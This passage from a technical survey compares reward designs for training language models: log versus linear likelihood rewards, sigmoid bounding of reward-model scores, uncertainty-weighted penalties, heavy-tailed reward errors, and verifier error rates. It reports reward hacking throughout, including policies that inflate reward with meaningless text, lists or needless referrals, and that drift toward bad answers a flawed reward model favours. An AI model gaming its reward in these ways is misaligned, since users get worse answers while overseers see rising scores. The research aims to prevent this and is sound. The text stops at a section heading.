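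Recent skill-discovery methods that use a discriminator also keep the logarithm. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) rewards the agent with the log-probability of its skill minus the log of the prior, but first trains an encoder on reference motions so that learning doesn't start from random behaviour alone. *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (2026) uses the same reward with several discriminators to diversify the skills. Each discriminator receives a different part of the robot's observations, whereas DISDAIN's discriminators all receive the same observation.

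A linear reward appears in imitation learning, where a discriminator estimates how likely it is that an action came from an expert. *Extrinsicaly Rewarded Soft Q Imitation Learning with Discriminator* (2024) uses half of this probability as the reward. The stated reason is to keep its range close to that of an earlier method, so the paper is a precedent for using a linear reward but doesn't test the noise argument.

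Part of the field has moved away from rewarding a classifier's probability. *COLLIE* (2026) lists methods that reward an agent for travelling far, for making transitions to which a model assigns low probability, or for reaching states that take many steps to reach. These rewards can also be noisy, but the errors come from estimates of distance or transition probability, so we can infer little about them from the measurements on digit classifiers.

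## Choosing between probability and log-probability rewards for language models

Li and colleagues found that a linear reward beat a logarithmic one when a discriminator was trained together with the policy. For language models that must produce long answers, the logarithmic reward does better. In the methods compared here, the model reads a prompt, writes its reasoning, and receives a reward based on the probability it then gives to a reference answer from the training data. These methods need no verifier, so they also work for data such as mathematical proofs, which are hard to check with a simple program.

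### Five ways to score a reference answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Let $p_t$ be the probability the model assigns to token $t$ of the reference answer, given the prompt, its own reasoning and the earlier answer tokens. One pass through the model computes this probability for all $n$ tokens of the reference answer, so the model doesn't have to write its own answer.

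| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Probability (VeriFree) | $P = \prod_t p_t$ |
| Mean token probability (RLPR) | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t p_t$ |
| Log-probability | $\ln P = \sum_t \ln p_t$ |
| Length-averaged log-probability | $\frac{1}{n}\ln P$ |
| Log of a group average (JEPO) | $\ln \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} P_i$ |

In the last row, the model writes $G$ pieces of reasoning for the same prompt, and $P_i$ is the probability of the reference answer after the $i$-th piece.

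The log-probability is an increasing transformation of the probability, so both rank any two pieces of reasoning in the same order. Dividing by the length rescales all the rewards for one prompt equally, which changes only how much each prompt counts. The mean token probability, however, can reverse that order. For example, token probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 have a product of 0.25 and a mean of 0.5, while 0.9 and 0.2 have a lower product, 0.18, but a higher mean, 0.55.

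### Why VeriFree matches exact-match rewards

Suppose that after some reasoning the reference answer has a probability of 0.3. If the model then writes an answer and receives 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, its reward has a mean of 0.3 and a variance of 0.21. VeriFree uses the probability itself as the reward, so this reasoning always receives 0.3. In *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove that the two rewards have the same expected gradient and that the variance of the VeriFree estimate is never higher, because it replaces a random answer with the average over all possible answers.

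The proof assumes that only one string is correct. If a right answer can be written in several ways, VeriFree rewards only the reference version, like a verifier that compares text. In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues added equivalent answers to the training data, and the model improved only slightly.

They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes and tested them on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects. VeriFree scored 46.9, 63.5 and 67.2 per cent, against 47.0, 63.0 and 65.9 for training with a separate verifier model. The verifier runs also included penalties for format and answer length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of lower variance. The training answers were all shorter than seven tokens.

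### What happens when the answer is long

Suppose a reference answer has 100 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9. The whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003 and a log-probability of −10.5. If better reasoning raises each token's probability to 0.91, the answer's probability rises to about 0.00008 and its log-probability to −9.4. The probability reward has risen by only 0.00005, while the log-probability reward has risen by 1.1.

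A larger step size can't fix this if the data contain answers of different lengths. In a 20-token answer, the same improvement per token raises the probability by 0.03, about 560 times as much, so the shorter answer would dominate training.

The gradients show what else the logarithm changes. The model that computes the reward is also the one in training, so it can raise the reward both by writing better reasoning $z$ and by predicting the reference answer better after the same reasoning:

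$$\nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[P] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[P\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(z) + P\,\nabla_\theta \ln P\bigr]$$

$$\nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[\ln P] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ln P\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(z) + \nabla_\theta \ln P\bigr]$$

With the probability reward, both terms contain the factor $P$, so they nearly vanish when $P$ is tiny. With the log-probability reward, the second term keeps its full size. This term is the gradient of supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict the reference answer.

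Zhou and colleagues warn that the second term can train the model to give an answer that contradicts its reasoning. If the reasoning concludes that seven apples remain and the reference answer is 6, the term still trains the model to write "6" after the faulty reasoning. Multiplying by $P$ reduces the weight of such cases, but on long answers it reduces the weight of every case.

### The comparison on short and long answers

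Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared all five rewards on two small models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct. For short answers they used two sets of mathematics problems, MATH and DeepScaleR. For long answers they used Alpaca, which contains general instructions and responses, and the proofs in NuminaMath. Except with JEPO, they used the mean reward of the other samples for the same prompt as the baseline and didn't divide by the standard deviation.

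The next table gives the percentage of short answers that were correct, averaged over two training runs. The first number in each cell is for greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. The second is for sampling tokens according to their probabilities. These runs used 32 samples per prompt and left out JEPO.

| Training | Llama, MATH | Qwen, MATH | Llama, DeepScaleR | Qwen, DeepScaleR |
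|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 / 10.8 | 21.2 / 16.6 | 10.1 / 5.2 | 14.0 / 11.0 |
| Exact-match reward | 42.7 / 41.4 | 55.9 / 55.4 | 28.6 / 28.5 | 38.3 / 38.6 |
| Probability | 44.2 / 41.4 | 56.5 / 53.3 | 31.8 / 28.5 | 38.7 / 36.8 |
| Mean token probability | 44.0 / 38.4 | 57.4 / 47.3 | 30.8 / 21.7 | 39.2 / 28.8 |
| Log-probability | 43.3 / 34.7 | 56.8 / 44.2 | 32.4 / 18.0 | 37.9 / 25.8 |
| Length-averaged log-probability | 43.7 / 34.8 | 56.1 / 42.5 | 32.2 / 18.3 | 38.1 / 25.8 |
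| Supervised fine-tuning, no reasoning | 14.4 / 10.0 | 18.3 / 12.0 | 9.9 / 5.1 | 11.5 / 6.5 |

With greedy decoding, the probability and log-probability rewards give results within one percentage point of each other in every case, but with sampling the probability reward leads by 7 to 11 points.

The ranking reverses when the models are compared by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the reference answers. A perplexity of 2 is equivalent to choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. On the short answers, perplexity was 1.6 to 2.3 after training with log-probability rewards, 5.9 to 15.3 with probability rewards and 8.3 to 34.9 with exact-match rewards. After supervised fine-tuning it was 2.0 to 2.7.

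Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest that log-probability rewards produce smoother predictions. This could explain all three results, because the average log reward is highest when the probabilities are accurate, while the average linear reward is highest when they are overconfident, as in the example of the 8 and the 9. Suppose the reasoning leaves two candidate answers, and the first is right 60 per cent of the time over many similar prompts. The log-probability reward trains the model to report 0.6 and 0.4, while the probability reward trains it to give the first candidate a probability of 1. Greedy decoding picks the first candidate either way and is right 60 per cent of the time. Sampling is also right 60 per cent of the time after training with the probability reward, but only 52 per cent after training with the log-probability reward. The log-trained model has better perplexity because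 it gives some probability to the second candidate when that one is right.

The digit reader's classifier avoided this problem because it didn't train on the reward, but here one network is both policy and classifier.

For long answers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured only perplexity. The numbers in brackets are the average length of the reasoning in tokens, including formatting, so a length of 5 means no reasoning.

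| Training | Llama, proofs | Qwen, proofs | Llama, Alpaca | Qwen, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.62 (474) | 3.27 (226) | 3.85 (134) | 4.04 (84) |
| Probability | 3.62 (470) | 3.27 (225) | 4.84 (59) | 3.66 (17) |
| Mean token probability | 3.05 (9) | 2.78 (10) | 2.59 (9) | 2.46 (15) |
| Log-probability | 3.04 (9) | 2.77 (5) | 2.56 (14) | 2.44 (17) |
| Length-averaged log-probability | 3.06 (9) | 2.78 (9) | 2.57 (14) | 2.44 (14) |
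| JEPO | 3.04 (34) | 2.78 (14) | 2.57 (15) | 2.45 (17) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.04 (5) | 2.77 (5) | 2.56 (5) | 2.44 (5) |

Models trained with the probability reward learned nothing about the proofs. Before training, Llama's log-probability on the proofs averaged −1.29 per token, so a 100-token proof would have a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁶, which 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds to zero. All samples then receive almost the same reward, so learning must be slow.

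Mean token probability comes within 0.03 of log-probability on all four long-answer tests, so the paper's conclusion that log-probability is the only reward that works well in every setting is too strong. The probability of the whole answer is the one reward that clearly fails.

### Why the reasoning disappears

On long answers, the log-probability reward only matches supervised fine-tuning, and it does so by nearly eliminating the reasoning. On the mathematics problems, the reasoning also got shorter at first but recovered as training continued.

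Kwiatkowski and colleagues traced the initial drop to the untrained model. They generated 1,000 pieces of reasoning for each of 100 problems and found that, for a given problem, longer reasoning tended to go with a lower log-probability of the reference answer. The policy gradient therefore favours short reasoning from the start. The correlation doesn't appear with the probability reward, which maps these low log-probabilities to values near zero.

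Two of the remedies they tried, a penalty for moving away from the initial model and a penalty for short reasoning, preserved the reasoning, but the predictions got worse. They also tried starting from a model already trained to predict answers that follow a piece of reasoning. Its reasoning settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but it still did no better than supervised fine-tuning. Why the reasoning recovers on short answers and not on long ones remains unexplained. One suggestion they make is that a long answer gives the model enough room to reason internally as it writes the answer.

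In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did beat supervised fine-tuning on proofs, using JEPO on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. According to Kwiatkowski and colleagues, those runs were about ten times as long, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. Much of the gain also depended on the supervised term. Without it, the 70-billion-parameter model learned more slowly and levelled off at a worse likelihood. So a designer with long answers and a limited budget has little reason to prefer any of these rewards to supervised fine-tuning, which is simpler.

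### JEPO and the Jensen gap

The probability that a model gives the reference answer to a prompt is the average of $P$ over all the reasoning it might write. The log-probability reward averages $\ln P$ instead, which by Jensen's inequality is at most the logarithm of that average. The gap here comes from real differences between pieces of reasoning, whereas earlier it came from a classifier's errors.

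Tang and colleagues express the gap as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The two distributions here are the model's own distribution over reasoning and a version of it that gives more weight to reasoning that makes the reference answer likely. The gap is zero only if the reference answer is equally likely after any reasoning the model writes.

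Suppose half of the reasoning leads to $P = 0.5$ and half to $P = 0.01$. The average probability is 0.255, whose logarithm is −1.37, but the average log-probability is −2.65. The gap of 1.28 is a penalty for inconsistency, and it could cause training to favour reasoning that never fails badly over reasoning that often works.

JEPO shrinks the gap by averaging the probabilities in a group before taking the logarithm. In the example, groups of two reduce the gap to 0.64 and groups of four to 0.23. JEPO credits each piece of reasoning with the log of the group's average probability minus the same quantity calculated without that piece.

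On MATH, Tang and colleagues found that groups of four samples worked noticeably better than single samples. On held-out problems, groups of four did about as well as training with a program that checks whether two formulas are equivalent. Kwiatkowski and colleagues saw no strong difference between JEPO and plain log-probability with greedy decoding, and judged JEPO's extra complexity unjustified. But in their runs with four samples per prompt, JEPO scored 3.5 to 6.2 points higher than log-probability in all four short-answer settings when the model sampled its answers, so the complexity may be justified for a model that will be used with sampling.

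The two papers also seem to disagree about length. Tang and colleagues warn that JEPO works badly on proofs if the designer divides each log-probability by the answer's length, but length-averaging did little harm in the later comparison. A likely reason is that the division only rescales the reward when there is a single sample, whereas in JEPO it comes before the group average, so JEPO no longer averages the probabilities of whole answers.

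### How one token can dominate

The logarithm also has a drawback, which is that one unlikely token can dominate the reward. *RLPR* illustrates this with a three-token answer whose token probabilities are 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 after one piece of reasoning, and 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9 after another. The product rises fivefold, from 0.006 to 0.032, and the log-probability rises by 1.61, from −5.07 to −3.46. Raising the other two probabilities to 1 would have added only 0.46 to the log-probability. The mean token probability barely changes, from 0.537 to 0.550.

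A very low probability is often weak evidence about the quality of the reasoning. The model may assign a low probability to the first token of the reference wording because it was about to use a synonym. In the 100-token answer, reducing a single token's probability from 0.9 to 0.0001 lowers the log-probability from −10.5 to −19.6, as much as reducing all 100 tokens from 0.9 to about 0.82. The mean probability falls only from 0.900 to 0.891.

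*RLPR* tested the averaging on Qwen2.5-7B with two benchmarks, TheoremQA and Minerva. With the mean token probability, the model scored 55.4 and 56.5. With the product, it scored 33.5 and 34.2, below the untrained model's 41.4 and 37.6. Other changes to the method had much smaller effects. For instance, leaving out the subtraction of the no-reasoning score lowered the scores by 2.7 and 2.4 points. The training data weren't restricted to very short answers, which probably explains why the product did so much worse here than in VeriFree's experiments.

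These results are evidence against the product, but they do not test the logarithm. In Kwiatkowski and colleagues' short-answer table, the mean token probability scores three to four points higher than log-probability with sampling and about the same with greedy decoding. The mean token probability is a reasonable compromise when answers vary in length and wording.

### Why the discriminator results differ

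In the discriminator experiments, differences between small probabilities often reflected estimation error, which the logarithm magnified. For a language model, the relevant quantity is the model's own probability of the reference answer, which it computes exactly apart from rounding. Small differences between small probabilities are therefore real, including on long answers, where all the probabilities are small.

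Neither group of researchers tested this interpretation. One test would be to add random errors to the token probabilities before calculating the rewards and see whether the logarithm loses its advantage. Drifting rewards may also do less harm here, because the baseline comes from samples drawn at the same time rather than from past rewards.

The probability is an exact measure only of how likely the model is to write one particular answer. If the intended reward is the quality of the answer, the probability is again a noisy measure. Gupta and Joshi note that probability rewards give too little credit to correct paraphrases. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that rewards become easier to exploit as they rely less on independent evidence.

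The probability of the reference answer is a better proxy for correctness on some tasks than on others. During one VeriFree run, its average had a correlation of 0.82 with accuracy on MMLU-Pro. *RLPR* tested rewards against human right-or-wrong labels for sampled answers to 100 prompts. On general questions, the mean token probability ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for a verifier model. But when Tang and colleagues trained a model with a formula checker on problems with more complicated answers, its accuracy rose while the likelihood of the reference answers did not improve. The checker accepts many ways of writing the same answer, and the model had become better at writing correct answers in forms that differed from the reference.

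## Limiting the scores of a learned reward model

A probability can't exceed 1, but a reward model's score has no upper limit. Developers usually train the model on pairs of answers with the Bradley–Terry formula, which predicts how often people will prefer answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for a prompt $x$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\bigl(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

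If the scores of two answers to the same prompt differ by 2, the reward model predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer 88 per cent of the time. The predictions depend only on such gaps, so adding 100 to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change them. The training data therefore don't determine where zero lies, as Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. A score of 3 can be excellent for one prompt and poor for another. Subtracting a baseline for each prompt removes this offset from raw scores, but if the scores are to go through a curved transformation, a reference score from the same prompt has to be subtracted first.

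### Why high scores contain positive errors

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. The models gave widely different scores to one short answer about who created Superman.

Suppose that the intended scores of the answers to one prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that the reward model's errors are independent of them and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, half of an answer's distance above the mean score is then error, so an answer that scores 4 above the mean has an intended score only about 2 above it. The highest score among 100 answers is on average about 3.5 above the mean, and about 1.8 of that is error. The errors average zero over all answers, but selecting high-scoring answers favors those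 with positive errors. Training has the same effect more gradually, because it makes high-scoring answers more likely.

### The transformations in use

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares five transformations. Here $\mu$ and $s$ are the running mean and standard deviation of the scores.

| Transformation | Formula | Reference point |
|---|---|---|
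| Standardising | $(r-\mu)/s$ | Running mean |
| Clipping | $r$, kept between $\mu - s$ and $\mu + s$ | Running mean |
| Min–max rescaling | $(r-r_{\min})/(r_{\max}-r_{\min})$ | Running minimum |
| Centred log-sigmoid | $\ln\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$ | A good answer to the same prompt |
| Centred sigmoid | $\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$ | The starting model's answer to the same prompt |

Standardising and min–max rescaling are linear functions of the score at any given moment. They shrink errors and real differences by the same factor, so an extreme score stays just as extreme relative to the others.

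Wang and colleagues derived the log-sigmoid from a definition of the goal. They call an answer good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference answer, and they want the policy to favour answers in proportion to their probability of being good. RLHF usually includes a KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$. With a penalty of weight $\beta$ and a reward $u$, the best policy is

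$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{u(x,y)/\beta}$$

If $u$ is the logarithm of the probability of being good, then $\exp(u/\beta)$ is that probability raised to the power $1/\beta$. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability is $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$.

For example, suppose people would prefer one answer to the reference 99 per cent of the time and another 99.9 per cent of the time. With $\beta = 1$, raw scores multiply the second answer's probability relative to the first by 10, although few people would notice the difference. The log-sigmoid multiplies it by 1.01.

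For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues set the reference at the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt, estimated from 64 sampled answers. For harmlessness, they used the scores of variations of "I can't answer that". Subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid made no difference, and the log-sigmoid without a reference did worse than raw scores. Models trained with both won more comparisons than models trained on raw scores at every distance from the starting model. They were also less prone to format answers as lists and tell users to consult a professional, two habits that the reward models scored too highly.

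The log-sigmoid also changes the result of adding rewards for two properties. Suppose one answer beats the reference 90 per cent of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another does so 45 per cent of the time on one and 99 per cent on the other. The two answers' raw scores have equal sums. The summed log-sigmoid rewards favour the balanced answer, because adding logarithms multiplies the probabilities and its product is 1.8 times as large.

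Fu and colleagues use the probability $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$ itself as the reward and call the method Preference as Reward (PAR). This is the linear reward, whereas Wang and colleagues use the log reward. With several reference answers, PAR averages the probabilities.

They argue that the reward should be bounded, because very large rewards are hard for the critic to predict. The critic is the network that estimates future reward in algorithms such as PPO. They also argue that the reward should rise quickly at first and then level off. The sigmoid is steepest near zero, where the centred scores start because the policy begins as a copy of the reference model. It levels off at high scores, where they found reward hacking more likely.

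Their theorem adds little to this argument. It bounds the variance of the total discounted reward by $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is a million for the discount factor of 0.999 they used, and it applies to any reward of the same size, whatever its shape.

### What happens to noise and to real differences

The slope of the sigmoid is $\sigma(c)(1-\sigma(c))$, where $c$ is the centred score, and the slope of the log-sigmoid is $1-\sigma(c)$. The table shows the effect on a score that is 1 too high half the time and 1 too low the other half (a noise standard deviation of 1), and how much a real improvement of 0.1 raises the reward.

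| Centred score | Sigmoid slope | Noise after sigmoid | Improvement after sigmoid | Log-sigmoid slope | Noise after log-sigmoid | Improvement after log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.0007 | 0.993 | 0.99 | 0.099 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.049 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.0006 | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.0006 |

The improvement is about a tenth of the noise in every row. Neither function makes two similar answers much easier to tell apart, which agrees with the earlier result for small errors. In the update, the sigmoid gives the most weight to answers close to the reference, while the log-sigmoid leaves the differences among poor answers almost as they are in the raw scores and flattens only those among high-scoring answers.

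The log reward was risky for the digit reader because an error of fixed size in a small probability becomes a large error in its logarithm. Here the error is in the score, and the logarithm doesn't enlarge it. At a centred score of −5, the probability is 0.0067, and noise of ±1 in the score changes it to 0.018 or 0.0025. After taking the logarithm, the error is about 1, no larger than in the raw score.

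The log-sigmoid therefore suits a policy that still does badly on many prompts. If all the answers to a hard prompt have centred scores between −6 and −4, the sigmoid gives them rewards between 0.002 and 0.018. The policy then learns little from that prompt unless the algorithm rescales the rewards for each prompt separately.

### Comparing the transformations in training

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one epoch on about 33,000 examples from the UltraFeedback preference data set. Their reward model ranked about 70 per cent of test pairs correctly. They compared the trained models with the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, with a correction for answer length, and on MT-Bench, which scores conversations from 0 to 10. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the responses.

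| Reward | AlpacaEval wins against starting model | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 899 | 4.6 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.9 |
| Standardised | 0.0% | 3,183 | 1.5 |
| Clipped | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.3 |
| Min–max | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.9 |
| Centred log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.8 |
| Centred sigmoid | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.1 |

With raw scores, the reward kept rising while the win rate fell. For example, the policy answered a request for slides on chip design in aerospace with a string of grand technical phrases that had almost no meaning.

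Min–max scaling, which is a straight line, came within four points of the sigmoid, so the sigmoid's curve can't explain most of the gain. The size of the rewards relative to the KL penalty may explain it instead, since halving every reward has the same effect on the best policy as doubling the penalty. Fu and colleagues used a very small penalty weight, 0.005. In a separate test without a sigmoid, raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate. Comparing policies at equal distances from the starting policy, as Wang and colleagues did, would help to separate the effect of the curve from that of reward size.

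The penalty may also have put the log-sigmoid at a disadvantage. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues used the log-sigmoid with penalty weights of about 0.02 to 0.14, which are at least four times as large as the weight in this comparison, though their models were different.

Clipping probably failed because its limits followed the running mean of the policy's scores, so the ceiling rose as the scores rose. Fixed ceilings did reduce reward hacking in another of Fu and colleagues' tests.

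The best evidence for the sigmoid's shape comes from a second epoch of training, in which the win rate fell with min–max rescaling but stayed high with the sigmoid. The reference point mattered too. A sigmoid of the raw score did much worse, though one reference answer per prompt worked about as well as ten. A steeper sigmoid centred at 3 had a slope of only about 0.0004 at zero, so the policy learned slowly at first and hacked the reward later.

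The sigmoid may not flatten in the right place. Fu and colleagues found that its output matched the judged win rate up to about 0.8 and was less reliable above that. An output of 0.8 corresponds to a centred score of 1.4, where the sigmoid still has 64 per cent of its maximum slope. The slope doesn't fall to a tenth of its maximum until the centred score reaches 3.6. Fu and colleagues leave open how quickly the reward should level off.

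The comparison on a second data set, HH-RLHF, included only the sigmoid and raw scores. With PPO and raw scores, Gemma2-9B's reward rose for a while without its answers improving, then collapsed after about 2,600 steps as the win rate fell to zero. Llama3.1-8B also collapsed. Both models remained stable with the sigmoid, and Llama's win rate stayed above 60 per cent. Qwen3-4B improved gradually with either reward.

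The gains were smaller with GRPO, which has no critic. Llama's win rate fell from about 68 to 52 per cent with raw scores and ended near 62 per cent with the sigmoid. Qwen did slightly better with raw scores, at 84 per cent against 81. This fits Fu and colleagues' view that much of the benefit comes from a steadier critic, which is separate from errors in the reward model. The sigmoid had little effect on the best checkpoint of a run, and mainly made the choice of when to stop training less critical.

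### Using an estimate of the noise

A sigmoid maps two equal scores to the same value, even if one is much less certain. Banerjee and colleagues instead estimate the variance $\sigma^2(x,y)$ of each score and multiply the KL penalty for that answer by it. The policy can then move more freely towards answers with reliable scores than towards answers with uncertain ones.

They illustrate the idea with three possible answers, the worst of which has the noisiest score. In 1,000 simulated draws of the scores, a policy that did not use the variances ended up worse than the starting policy 39 per cent of the time, compared with 0.15 per cent for a policy that used them. The example favours the method, because the noisy answer is also the worst and the policy is given the exact variances. If the best answer had the noisiest score, the same caution would limit the policy's improvement.

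Banerjee and colleagues give the best policy as $\pi_0$ weighted by $\exp(\hat R/(\beta\sigma^2))$, where $\hat R$ is the estimated score. This formula is incomplete. The exact solution multiplies $\pi_0$ by

$$\exp\left(\frac{\hat R(x,y)-\lambda(x)}{\beta\,\sigma^2(x,y)} - 1\right)$$

where $\lambda(x)$ makes the probabilities for the prompt add up to 1. Without $\lambda(x)$, adding the same number to every score would change the policy, even though the zero point is arbitrary.

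One test used the mean and variance of ten trained reward models' scores and compared 80 GPT-2 policies trained with each method. A larger reward model served as the intended reward. The share of policies that scored lower than the starting policy fell from 29 to 5 per cent, with no significant difference in average reward. In six further tests, where a language model gave a range of scores for each answer, the share fell by between 5 and 29 percentage points.

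These experiments don't fully separate the value of knowing the variances from the effect of a stronger penalty. Ordinary PPO had a penalty weight of 1. On a scale from 1 to 100, a range only 10 points wide has a variance of about 8, so the variance-aware policies probably stayed closer to the starting policy. A fairer control would multiply the ordinary penalty by the average variance. The method also can't detect an error that all ten reward models share.

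Another approach is to drop answers with unreliable scores from the update. *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models* (2024) chooses which scores to keep using $R^2$, the share of the variation in actual performance that the remaining scores account for. On programming problems, the reward model was more reliable in some score ranges, such as above 0.8. Fu and colleagues found the opposite for dialogue, where high preference probabilities were unreliable. High scores are therefore not always the least reliable, though the two results use different scales.

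Filtering is more drastic than flattening because a dropped answer contributes nothing to training, while an answer on the flat part of a sigmoid still gets a higher reward than a poor answer and can still become more likely. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) filters answers by checking whether scores for the individual reasoning steps agree with the score for the final answer, which can reveal errors that the final score alone would not reveal.

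### When a bad answer has the highest score

If the reward model consistently scores a bad answer above a good one, no increasing transformation can reverse their order. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three answers of quality 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, which the starting policy produces 49, 49 and 2 per cent of the time. The reward is 0.6 times the quality plus 0.4 times an irrelevant feature. If the feature is 1 for the worst answer and 0 for the others, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

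The starting policy has an average quality of 0.74. With a KL penalty of weight 0.1, the best policy mostly moves probability from the second answer to the first, and the average rises to 0.82. With a weight of 0.02, the best policy gives the worst answer 86 per cent of the time, and the average falls to 0.47.

A fixed ceiling can still help by creating a tie. If the designer caps the reward at 0.5, the first and third answers get the same reward, so the KL penalty keeps them in their original ratio of 49 to 2. Even with a very small penalty, the worst answer's share never exceeds 4 per cent, and the average quality approaches 0.88. But this works only because the bad answer was originally rare. A sigmoid shrinks the gap between the two rewards without closing it, so with a weak enough penalty the worst answer still gets most of the probability.

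### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that a KL penalty can't be relied on when reward errors have such a tail, because some policies can earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy and giving answers no better than it does.

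A policy can raise its average reward a lot by giving an extreme answer very rarely. Suppose that the starting policy's rewards exceed $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, and a new policy raises that probability to $1/t$. The average reward rises by more than 1 for any large $t$, but the KL divergence is 0.08 at $t = 100$ and only 0.0017 at $t = 10{,}000$. If the starting policy's rewards are standard normal instead, raising the probability of exceeding $t$ to $1/t$ requires a KL divergence of 2.5 at $t = 5$ and 5.0 at $t = 10$, so the divergence grows as the answers become more extreme.

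Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty can raise the intended reward without limit if the errors have light tails and don't depend on an answer's quality, and if quality has no upper limit. The result can fail when the errors do depend on quality. In one of their examples, the errors average zero at every level of quality, but only answers of middling quality have any error, so nearly all of the very highest scores belong to middling answers.

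The scores from the two public reward models tested seemed to have light tails. One was tested on 16,000 answers from a chat model. A search for high-scoring text also found nothing extreme enough to exploit easily. Other reward models, or stronger searches, could give different results.

Limiting each answer's reward before averaging rules out this kind of unbounded gain. Applying a sigmoid to the average reward doesn't, because rare extreme answers can still drive the average up. A limit can also remove differences that matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent that would have no reason to care about very large gains or losses if its rewards were capped.

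The designer can instead change the penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha > 1$:

$$D_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{\alpha-1}\right]$$

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so a huge ratio on a rare answer adds little to the divergence. The Rényi divergence averages a power of the ratio. In the heavy-tailed example, the Rényi divergence of order 2 rises from 4.6 at $t = 100$ to 9.2 at $t = 10{,}000$, while the KL divergence falls.

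To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO after raising the size of each score to a power of up to 10 and keeping its sign. This preserves every ranking, but with a power of 8, a score of 3 becomes 6,561 while a score of 1 stays at 1. With the KL penalty, training became unstable, and a higher reward no longer reliably meant a higher score from a stronger reward model. Higher-order Rényi penalties made the relationship between the reward and the stronger model's score steadier. But Zhang and colleagues' theorem limits only the observed reward, so an answer that the reward model wrongly ranks first can still gain probability.

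## Correcting pass-or-fail rewards for known error rates

A sigmoid can flatten a reward model's scores where they are least reliable, but a verifier's verdict leaves nothing to flatten. If $r$ is either 0 or 1, then for any increasing $g$

$$g(r) = g(0) + \bigl(g(1)-g(0)\bigr)\,r$$

When each answer gets one pass-or-fail verdict, transforming the reward with $g$ only multiplies it by $g(1)-g(0)$ and adds the constant $g(0)$. A baseline removes the constant and the step size can offset the multiplier, so changing the shape of $g$ can't trade information for less noise. The designer can instead measure how often the verifier passes wrong answers and how often it fails correct ones, then use these rates to correct the reward.

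### How random errors shrink the reward difference

Let $\rho_+$ be the verifier's false-positive rate and $\rho_-$ its false-negative rate. Suppose that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right. A right answer then passes with probability $1-\rho_-$ and a wrong one with probability $\rho_+$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = \rho_+ + J\,r^*, \qquad J = 1-\rho_+-\rho_-$$

The signal factor $J$ is the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers, which is 1 for a perfect verifier. With a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.3, right answers average 0.7 and wrong ones 0.1, so $J$ is 0.6. A verifier that assigns rewards by coin toss has $J = 0$, and one with a negative $J$ gives wrong answers a higher average reward than right ones.

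The constant $\rho_+$ doesn't affect the expected policy gradient, which is therefore $J$ times the gradient from perfect rewards. The two gradients point in the same direction as long as $J$ is positive.

### An unbiased replacement reward

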